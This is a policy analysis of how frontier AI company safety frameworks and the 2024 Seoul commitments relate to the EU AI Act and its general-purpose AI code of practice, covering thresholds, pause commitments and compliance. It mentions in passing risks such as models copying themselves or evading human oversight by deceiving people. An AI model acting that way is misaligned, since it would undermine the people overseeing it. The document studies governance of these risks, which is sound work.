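# From the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments to the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

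## Company safety frameworks and EU law before May 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary pledges that sixteen AI companies made at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The total later rose to twenty. The pledges concern frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in capability. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, which sets out how it will assess severe risks from its models, what would trigger safeguards, and who decides. On 10 July 2025, the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU code). Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to write a similar but more detailed document. Signing is voluntary, but the duties behind the code are legally binding under the EU's AI Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate and fine companies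 that neglect them.

Three leading developers had already written safety frameworks when the Seoul summit opened in May 2024, and EU negotiators had agreed in December 2023 that providers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate severe risks. The EU therefore did not derive this duty from the Seoul commitments, and the main question still open in May 2024 was how it would work in practice.

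### Where safety frameworks came from

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, developed the idea in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that each developer write down how much capability it could handle safely with its existing protections, and under what conditions it would stop deploying or scaling up its models until those protections improved. METR said a good policy needed limits (the test results that would make it unsafe to continue), protections, evaluations frequent enough to catch warning signs, a response that included readiness to pause, and a way for outsiders to check that the company was following the policy.

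A policy of halting development only when tests find dangerous capabilities appealed partly because both people who expected catastrophe and people who thought the worry premature could accept it. Such a policy depends on reliable tests, and METR conceded that the science of these evaluations was very new.

Competition was the other difficulty, since careless companies might continue scaling after a cautious one stopped. METR proposed an escape clause that would, in some scenarios, let a company continue if it judged its rivals' scaling unacceptably risky and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The company would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities explicitly that its own scaling was no longer safe.

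METR expected voluntary commitments to fall short, and it saw the policies as practice for later regulation, not a substitute for it. Companies would try out tests and safeguards, outsiders would criticise them, and regulators could then borrow the methods and hire the people who had worked on them. In its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for Californian and EU law, OpenAI acknowledges drawing on METR's proposal.

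In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave the White House voluntary commitments to test their models and secure them against theft. The British government then asked developers for their policies on "responsible capability scaling" ahead of its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. Anthropic's reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, restated the company's promise to pause.

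### One threshold, from test to pause

That promise came from the first policy of this kind, which Anthropic (2023) put into effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's page appeared. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but pose no significant risk of catastrophe. It defined catastrophe as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly attributable to a model.

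A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy and sustain itself without human help. The second trigger includes numbers, so it best illustrates the if-then logic.

1. The capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards, is a pass on at least half of a set of test tasks. Each task would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One success in ten attempts counts as a pass, because Anthropic expected that a little more work could easily turn occasional success into regular success.
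2. Anthropic runs the evaluation whenever a model's "effective compute" has grown fourfold, even in the middle of training, and every three months in any case. Effective compute is a measure of training effort that also credits better methods, as if the developer had used more computing power.
3. If the model passes, Anthropic must have the ASL-3 security measures running before training continues. Criminals and other non-state attackers should be unlikely to succeed in stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and states should be able to steal them only at significant expense.
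4. If those measures are not ready, training pauses while staff work out whether the test was too sensitive. If it was, they write a better one and update the policy before going on. If the model really is close to ASL-3, training stays paused until the security is in place. And if the model has already gone past the level, Anthropic locks down the weights and its leadership considers deleting them.

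Anthropic combined the fourfold interval with a safety buffer, aiming to set its tests so that a model would pass them at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. If a model narrowly fails a test and training continues, by the next test it will have almost four times the effective compute needed to pass, which is still less than the six times at which it would become dangerous. The remaining margin gives staff time to run the evaluation. The approach assumes that ability grows fairly predictably with compute and that testers elicit the model's full capabilities. Anthropic admitted that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on those capabilities.

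The requirements for releasing an ASL-3 model were stricter than those for storing one. Anthropic could release the model only if world-class experts spent many dozens of hours on each topic trying to get its help with a catastrophic attack, and failed. The company also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. It thus made a full pause commitment, promising not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below a stated level.

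Anthropic took a stricter approach to competitors than METR had suggested. It measured risk against a baseline of search engines and textbooks, and excluded other companies' models from that baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom". The marginal-risk clause is the reverse of this rule, since it lets a company relax its safeguards because rivals' models already pose a similar risk. Anthropic's exception was narrower. It could imagine loosening the restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments.

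Still, Anthropic could change the policy itself, and no outsider could force it to carry out the pause. Its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within the company's own governance, as long as the company published the change before acting on it. A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, reported on compliance to the board and the trust.

### The frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

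OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December, has the same basic structure but differs in its details. OpenAI rated each model as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. A model is rated medium for CBRN if it gives existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat, and high if it does so for anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course.

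OpenAI rated every model twice, before and after adding safeguards. It could deploy a model only if the second score was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that score was high or lower. OpenAI could therefore continue a project with a very dangerous underlying capability if it judged the safeguards strong enough to bring the score down. An internal Safety Advisory Group gave recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate made the decisions by default and could do so without the group. The board could reverse those decisions. OpenAI also promised independent audits of its evaluations, though the advisory group, the leadership or the board would decide when. It committed to testing more often than Anthropic did, with new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled.

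Google DeepMind published its framework last, on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul pledge. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss the document at the summit, so the approaching date may well have hastened its release, though the timing alone does not prove this. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) sets seven thresholds, called "critical capability levels", across autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. One is the ability to substantially speed up AI research at a leading laboratory, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning.

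Google DeepMind was much less specific about how it would respond when a model reached a threshold. It described five grades of security and four grades of deployment safeguard, but postponed deciding which grade each capability would require. If a model reached the warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests, so a hold was only one option. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, described the scheme as exploratory, with full implementation planned for early 2025, and wrote that safeguards should reflect the overall balance of benefits and risks. One forum post was titled *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*. The framework was the weakest of the three as a set of commitments, although its list of thresholds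 was about as concrete as any company's.

### What the AI Act already required

While the companies were writing these documents, the EU was finishing a law that would cover the same models. The Commission's original proposal, from 2021, had no rules for general-purpose AI. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 led both the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, to draft some. Their negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023. Parliament approved the text in March 2024, and the Council gave its final approval on 21 May, the same day as the Seoul pledge. The Act is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August.

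So the pledge cannot have caused the legal duty. If anything, emerging EU policy proposals had some influence on companies, since Anthropic named them, along with British and American proposals, among the inspirations for its 2023 policy.

Article 51 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act determines which general-purpose models carry systemic risk. The Act defines this as a large-scale risk specific to the most capable of these models, with significant effects on the EU market through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes such capabilities once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion elementary calculations). The Commission may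 adjust this threshold, but it is unchanged in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which carries the text as at 27 July 2026. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the presumption by showing that the model's actual capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

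Unlike the companies' thresholds, the compute figure determines only who comes under the rules and does not measure danger. A developer can estimate it before training starts, without testing anything. The EU rules also address a wider range of harms than the companies' frameworks. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives as examples help with chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models, which the frameworks also cover, as well as discrimination and disinformation at scale. Anthropic had expressly left bias and misinformation to its other safety work.

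Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. *Article 55*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, lists three other duties: providers must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. The AI Office is the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

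Unlike Anthropic's policy, Article 55 does not set a capability threshold or testing interval, specify how much risk is too much, or require a pause when safeguards lag behind. It also does not require providers to publish a safety framework.

Article 56 of the EU AI Act left that detail to codes of practice. The AI Office was to facilitate codes covering, among other things, the types of systemic risk and the procedures for assessing and managing them, "taking into account international approaches". That phrase allowed the codes to draw on whatever companies and governments agreed elsewhere. The codes were due by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could impose common rules itself, which gave companies a reason to take part in the drafting.

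The reasons for a code were partly practical and partly political. Legislators had added the duties late, for a technology that was changing quickly, and formal European standards take years, so providers could rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a standard existed. In a November 2023 paper, France, Germany and Italy had also objected to untested binding rules for these models and called instead for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The codes of practice, which neither Parliament nor the Council had proposed before, appear to come from that paper.

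A code under Article 56 never had the full force of law, although the 2024 wording of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The European Parliament and Council removed that power in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), reasoning that codes have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. A company that follows the code therefore has good evidence that it complies with the Act, but the AI Office can still find that it does not.

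### Soft law and hardening

Soft law means rules or promises that no court or regulator can enforce directly. All three company frameworks belong here, and so does the Seoul pledge. Hardening is the process by which such a rule gains legal force, but it can happen in more than one way. Kenneth Abbott and colleagues separated the possibilities in "The Concept of Legalization" (2000), an article about agreements between states whose terms suit company promises just as well. They used three dimensions, each a matter of degree:

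- Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds those it addresses. Article 55 binds a provider that has never promised anything, whereas Anthropic bound itself and could release itself.
- Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires. "Test at every fourfold increase in effective compute" is precise, and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" is not.
- Delegation is the authority that third parties have to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it, or add to it. OpenAI's chief executive decides whether a model meets OpenAI's own limits, but the AI Office decides whether a provider has met Article 55.

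In May 2024 the frameworks and the Act had nearly opposite strengths. Anthropic's policy was precise enough for an outsider to work out when a training run should stop, but nobody outside the company had the authority to stop it. The Act had obligation and delegation, but the relevant article was so general that competent lawyers could disagree about what it required for a particular model. A code could in principle combine the policy's precision with the Act's legal force. However, a rule can harden on one dimension while it suffers dilution (a loss of strength, scope or specificity) on another. For example, a code might give a regulator the power to enforce a duty to manage risk while dropping the fixed point for pausing.

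## What companies promised at Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of a summit they hosted together. The commitments extended the approach of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to companies that had no safety framework. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which is about a thousand words long and has a preamble and eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes".

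### The signatories

| Region | Signed on 21 May 2024 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| North America | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Europe | Mistral AI (France) | none |
| East Asia | Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), Zhipu.ai (China) | 01.AI, MiniMax (both China) |
| Middle East | G42, Technology Innovation Institute (both United Arab Emirates) | none |

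Four more organisations joined shortly before the Paris summit, which was the deadline for publishing frameworks. The update log on the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records new organisations on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened, and MLex (2025) named all four the same day. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose new model had just caused NVIDIA's share price to fall, did not join, and the commitments place no duty on companies that stay out.

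### The preamble

Each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the summit in France. This is the only promise in the text with a deadline, so it is the easiest to check. Twelve of the twenty companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

The next sentence in the preamble weakens much of what follows. Because the science is still developing, companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to the three outcomes may change, as long as they announce the change and give their reasons. On a narrow reading, a company may replace one test or safeguard with a better one. But the words in brackets equate the approaches with the paragraphs themselves, which leaves only the outcomes fixed. On that reading, a company could drop even its promise to halt a dangerous model without breaking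 the commitments, as long as it announced the change and explained why.

The companies also affirmed eight "current best practices". They would:

- have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find severe threats (red-teaming);
- work towards sharing information;
- protect unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal staff;
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
- help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
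- publicly report what their models can do, their limitations, and which uses are appropriate;
- prioritise research on risks to society;
- build AI that helps with "the world's greatest challenges".

Outsiders can check whether a company has published a report on a model, but they would struggle to show that it had failed to "work toward" sharing information.

The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which they define by comparison with "the most advanced models". A model therefore stops qualifying once better ones appear, even though it is no less dangerous than before, and a company can argue that a new release never qualified. OpenAI made an argument of this kind in 2025. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that OpenAI declined to publish a technical safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model", since the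 company's own reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks.

### Paragraph I: assessing risk

Companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, but only "as appropriate" before and during training. They should consider the model's capabilities, the context in which they develop and deploy it, and how well their safeguards work against foreseeable misuse. They should also consider outside evaluations, such as those by independent testers or their home governments, again "as appropriate". To prove a breach, someone would have to show that a company released a model without assessing it first. A company that used no outside testers could say it had not thought them appropriate.

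Throughout, the commitments use "will" for the main duties and "should" for many of the details that would make those duties demanding.

### Paragraph II: thresholds for intolerable risk

Each company must set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It must then assess whether a model has crossed these thresholds and monitor how close it is to them. The company should set the thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including its home government as appropriate, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of situations where a model would pose intolerable risk. Readers can check most of this in a company's published framework, and a framework without any thresholds does not meet the commitment.

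The level of the threshold is much harder to challenge. The phrase "would be deemed" leaves open who decides, and in practice the company does. The text does not list dangers that every framework must cover or limit the risk a company may tolerate. A company could satisfy the wording with a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years.

A closing note also allows companies to define a threshold by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts or "other relevant risk factors", but it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed it.

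A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. US aviation regulators, for example, say that failures preventing continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours, a figure that the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites. An AI company could in principle set a maximum yearly probability that its model contributes to an attack that kills a thousand people. A capability threshold instead identifies something the model can do, such as passing half of Anthropic's autonomy tasks.

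*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a research paper published a month after the summit, noted that companies were increasingly using capability thresholds but did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. It was therefore unclear whether their capability thresholds kept risk acceptable. To get from a test score to a probability of harm, a company would have to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how often its safeguards would fail, and how much damage would follow. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues questioned 166 experts, who generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating such risks were lacking. So companies mostly set limits on capabilities, which they can measure, rather than on the harm that paragraph II is about.

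### Paragraphs III and IV: safeguards and the promise to stop

Paragraph III requires companies to explain how they will identify and apply safeguards that keep risks within their thresholds, such as changing a model's behaviour or securing its weights. A framework without this explanation would breach the commitment, but each company chooses its own safeguards.

Paragraph IV covers what happens if a model reaches a threshold anyway:

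1. The company sets out in advance the explicit process it intends to follow.
2. Under that process, it develops and deploys the model further only if it assesses that the residual risk, meaning what remains after safeguards, would stay below the threshold.
3. "In the extreme", if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

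This is a commitment to pause, and it covers development as well as release. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, described it more narrowly in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, as thresholds beyond which companies "won't release their models". Journalists, including Sloan (2024) in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*, called it a "kill switch". That is misleading because the text does not expressly provide for shutting down a model already in use.

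The promise in paragraph IV has no exception for competition. It also lacks METR's escape clause, Anthropic's exception for an extreme emergency, and any marginal-risk clause, so on paper it is stricter than the documents that inspired it. A company could still take its rivals into account under paragraph II, by treating the models already on the market as one of the "other relevant risk factors" when it sets the threshold.

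The steps fit some frameworks better than others. OpenAI already scored its models again after adding safeguards, and the second score roughly measured residual risk. A company that has only capability thresholds has no such score, because a filter on the model's answers does not change what the model can do. The company has to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, and its duty to stop depends on that judgement more than on any test result.

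To prove that a company had broken paragraph IV, an outsider would need the published threshold, evidence that the residual risk exceeded it, and evidence that the company carried on anyway. Only the threshold is normally public. The rest would probably have to come from a leak or from the company's own reports, and a company that expected to exceed its threshold could revise it first and publish its reasons. Paragraph IV is strongly worded, but it cannot ensure that emergency prevention comes before commercial pressure, because the company under that pressure also sets the threshold and judges the safeguards. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) overstates its effect by describing it as "a strong pre-commitment" that ensures this.

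### Paragraphs V to VIII: investment, accountability and disclosure

Paragraph V requires companies to keep investing in their ability to carry out the first four paragraphs, and to contribute to and take account of emerging best practice and international standards. It sets no minimum level of investment, so only a company that stopped investing altogether would clearly be in breach.

Paragraph VI requires companies to "adhere to" the earlier commitments, assign responsibilities and provide sufficient resources. A company that published a framework and then ignored it would therefore break its promise. However, the accountability is internal, and the company decides what resources are sufficient.

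Paragraph VII requires companies to be publicly transparent about all of this, unless doing so would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate ...". Each company makes that judgment itself, and outsiders cannot easily challenge it without seeing what the company withheld. The company should still share the withheld details with trusted actors such as its home government, "as appropriate".

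Paragraph VIII requires companies to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing their models' risks, the adequacy of their safety frameworks, and their adherence to those frameworks. A company that involves no outsiders complies as long as it says so.

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro led to a dispute over whether the company had kept to this wording. According to TIME, Google released the model on 25 March 2025 and 22 days later published a document with a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April it published detailed results, which mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed the campaign group PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which accused Google of violating the commitments, particularly paragraph VIII. Google replied that it was fulfilling the commitments. It named several testers, including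 the British government's AI Security Institute, but said that the institute had received the model only after its release.

The complaint about delay is weaker than the one about outside testers. Neither paragraph VIII nor the best practice on public reporting has a deadline, and Google said shortly after the release that it had already run safety tests, as paragraph I requires. But Google left journalists' questions about government testing unanswered, and for about five months the public could not tell whether the institute had been involved, which is difficult to reconcile with a promise to explain outside testers' involvement.

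No one was responsible for settling the matter. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked the government to assess Google's compliance. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected signatories to stand by their agreements and that the institute had "ongoing discussions" with developers, but she gave no assessment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). Clark gave much the same answer when asked how the government would help ensure that all signatories honoured their promises.

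The Seoul text provides for no monitor, complaint route, sanction or procedure for removing a signatory. On the scales of Abbott and colleagues, it therefore has no delegation and no legal obligation. Its precision is uneven, because paragraph IV is clear about the consequence of crossing a threshold but leaves each company to define the threshold.

### What governments promised the next day

On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative agreed a separate statement, published in full in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China took part in the talks but did not sign. The ministers were more specific about dangers than the companies. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight,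 for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which risks would be severe without safeguards. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. The British government presented this as an agreement to develop shared risk thresholds, which overstated what the ministers had committed to.

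If the governments had agreed on thresholds, they might have strengthened the companies' pledge. Under paragraph II, a company's thresholds should align with relevant international agreements that its home government is party to. For example, an agreed threshold for help with biological weapons would have given critics an outside standard for judging a company's own.

No such standard emerged. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, held a public consultation on the subject in 2024, and Schuett and colleagues ran their survey alongside it. The experts broadly agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that thresholds should be verifiable by outsiders and enforceable by governments. They disagreed about how to justify particular thresholds and how many there should be. The results came out in August 2025, six months after the summit ministers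 had wanted proposals for.

At that summit, the AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together experts from AI companies, the nuclear and aviation industries and the EU's AI Office. Some participants thought that frontier AI was too new and too general in its uses for the kind of probabilities used in aviation. Others pointed out that the nuclear industry had also been new when it began discussing thresholds. The session ended with open questions, including what should happen when a model crosses a threshold.

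Researchers went on to propose risk thresholds in papers such as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026) still found no single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) places the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for clear and verifiable limits on universally unacceptable risks, in a line of work that began with the Seoul texts.

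### Praise and criticism at the time

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* collected endorsements, so the comments it quotes are favourable. Even so, several supporters valued the pledge mainly as a step towards law. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning AI researcher, welcomed the promise to halt models that pose extreme risks, but said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, thought the pledge helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected it to speed up the development of shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

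The companies' statements suggest that they did not all understand the commitments the same way. Anna Makanju of OpenAI compared the commitments to its Preparedness Framework. Aidan Gomez of Cohere listed misinformation, data security and bias among the most pressing concerns, and Nick Clegg of Meta promoted the company's open-source models. Neither Gomez nor Clegg mentioned thresholds or stopping development.

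That day, Sloan objected that the pledge had no legal weight, did not define specific thresholds and left out competitors who had not signed. Four developers had earlier agreed at the Bletchley summit to let the British institute test their models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to do so. Computer Weekly asked the responsible department whether voluntary promises were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, and a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit*).

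Others thought the approach itself was wrong. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*, Adam Cantwell-Corn of the campaign group Connected by Data called self-regulation a classic way for powerful industries to stave off effective rules. Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, noted that drug regulators first gained the power to keep products off the market, and standards developed from there. He argued that if governments negotiate voluntary standards first, companies can abandon them at any time, and the eventual rules may be largely the industry's own. Jamie Moles of the security firm ExtraHop was also unimpressed by the pledge, but thought the technology should develop further before governments intervened.

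The law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) partly defended the pledge, noting that voluntary commitments have long been used to govern new technologies and that these had brought in both American and Chinese companies. That breadth was an achievement, but it does not resolve Davies's concern about leverage. His warning fits Britain better than the EU, because Britain had helped to broker the pledge without a law behind it and by February 2025 had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI. The EU would negotiate the details after adopting the AI Act's binding duties.

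## Which companies published frameworks, and how much they commit to

Every company that had signed the Seoul commitments should have published a safety framework by the time the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. Twelve of the twenty have published one, although xAI had only a draft at the deadline. IBM and Samsung published other kinds of documents, and the other six had published nothing when METR last listed them.

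### The record of the twenty signatories

| Record | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework in place before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google, through Google DeepMind (May 2024) |
| First framework between the Seoul summit and March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Draft in February 2025, final version in August 2025 | xAI |
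| Document of another kind | IBM, Samsung Electronics |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

The companies' status comes from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists the documents that signatories have published. METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025, so any of these companies that published after the summit did so within a few weeks.

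xAI is the exception, because an earlier version of METR's list marks its document as a draft. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, date the final version to August 2025, six months after the deadline. A draft tells outsiders what a company is considering, but it is a poor way to keep a promise to publish the rules the company will follow.

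Nine of the twelve companies had no framework before the Seoul summit but had at least a draft within ten months. This is the best evidence that the pledge changed what companies did. Some might have written one anyway, since the AI Act was about to require them to manage severe risks, but the Act does not require them to publish it.

IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices but did not write a framework for severe risks. Samsung published a safety framework for on-device AI, which runs on the user's phone or other device. The pledge called for a framework "focused on severe risks", and METR counts neither document towards the twelve.

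The six companies that have not published a framework include all three Chinese signatories and Mistral, the only European signatory. Supporters had praised the pledge for including Chinese as well as American companies. Two of the Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, had joined only three days before the deadline.

Most of the companies that published a framework were not at the frontier. Stelling and colleagues count only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the leaders in capability, which leaves seven other companies that published one, including Cohere, Magic and Naver. It would therefore be a weak excuse for the companies that did not publish to say that they have nothing to write about because they do not build frontier AI.

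The excuse is especially weak for Mistral. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that neither Mistral nor Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had published a framework by 3 June 2026, when its evidence collection ended. On 6 October Mistral announced Mistral Large 4, its most capable model. It reported that the model ranked among the top five on an independent index of how well models find and fix security flaws. Before releasing the weights, Mistral let security specialists, selected partners and state authorities test a version with expanded cyber capabilities and reduced moderation. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) dates the release to 29 October.

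Such testing is useful, but a safety framework would also have specified in advance what result would stop the release. This matters more for a model that anyone can download, because the company cannot recall the copies. It is unclear whether Mistral has published a framework since June. It may have written one privately, because it has signed the EU code, which requires signatories to give the AI Office a framework. A private framework would not fulfil the Seoul promise to publish one.

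Zhipu has still not published the document it promised in Seoul, although its chief executive signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. No corporate leader from the other eight companies in the Future of Life Institute's index signed the letter. For the remaining four companies, the latest evidence is the study by Stelling and colleagues, who updated it in February 2026 or later and still listed all six companies' frameworks as missing.

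### Follow-up at the summits

The Seoul text made the Paris summit a deadline but didn't assign anyone there, or at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, to check which companies had met it. The experts who discussed thresholds in Paris focused on how to set them, not on which companies had done so.

Most of the available checking came from outside the summits. METR kept its list, and the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), written by independent experts, also counted twelve companies and added that implementation "can be mixed". The British government's AI Security Institute helped mainly with advice. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, by its researchers Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, summarised current thinking on how to write an effective framework, covering risk assessment, mitigation and governance. The researchers offered it as a starting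 point for discussion, so it gave companies practices to copy but did not assess whether they had kept their commitments.

General declarations have continued since. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, reaffirms a "common responsibility" to build safe and secure advanced AI.

### What the frameworks contain

In December 2025 METR compared the twelve frameworks and counted how many included each of nine common elements.

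| Element | Frameworks (of 12) | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | none |
| Accountability, such as oversight by a board or outsiders | 12 | none |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | none |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
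| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Testing that aims to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Every company says how it will protect deployed models and update its framework. The companies agree less about how to measure danger and when to stop because of it.

The two rows on halting matter most, because the pause commitment in the Seoul pledge covered both development and deployment. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft set conditions for halting both. Amazon, Naver and xAI have conditions for deployment alone, Magic and NVIDIA for development alone, and Cohere for neither. So only six of the twenty signatories had written the full pause commitment into their own rules, even when conditions are counted regardless of how firm they are.

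A company that sets no capability threshold has less clearly broken the pledge, which also allowed thresholds based on risk estimates or other factors. NVIDIA, for instance, scores risks by multiplying their likelihood, severity and observability. But a company that uses another method still has to say what result it would find intolerable.

The frameworks also cover different dangers. According to METR, every company's framework except Cohere's covers biological or chemical weapons, and six cover automated AI research. Meta covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind also includes harmful manipulation and misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Cohere concentrates on more familiar harms, such as malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory decisions and insecure code. It leaves out models that act autonomously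 or copy themselves because it considers the methods used to study these dangers still immature.

That view of the evidence is defensible, but it fits poorly with a pledge about severe risks. Companies wrote frameworks partly because they expected some dangers to emerge before anyone had good evidence about them.

Companies that cover the same danger can set very different thresholds. For biological weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's "high" threshold if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of Meta's threat scenarios.

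Suppose a rival has already released a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and a company then builds an equally capable one. The new model crosses the threshold under OpenAI's wording, because the rival's model did not exist in 2021. But under Meta's wording, the company could argue that it does not, since the novice could already use the rival's model. Meta's threshold can therefore become harder to reach as the industry's models become more dangerous.

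OpenAI can still take rivals into account at a later step. Its framework and the version of Anthropic's that METR examined both have marginal-risk clauses. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would add little risk if a competitor had passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards, and that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case.

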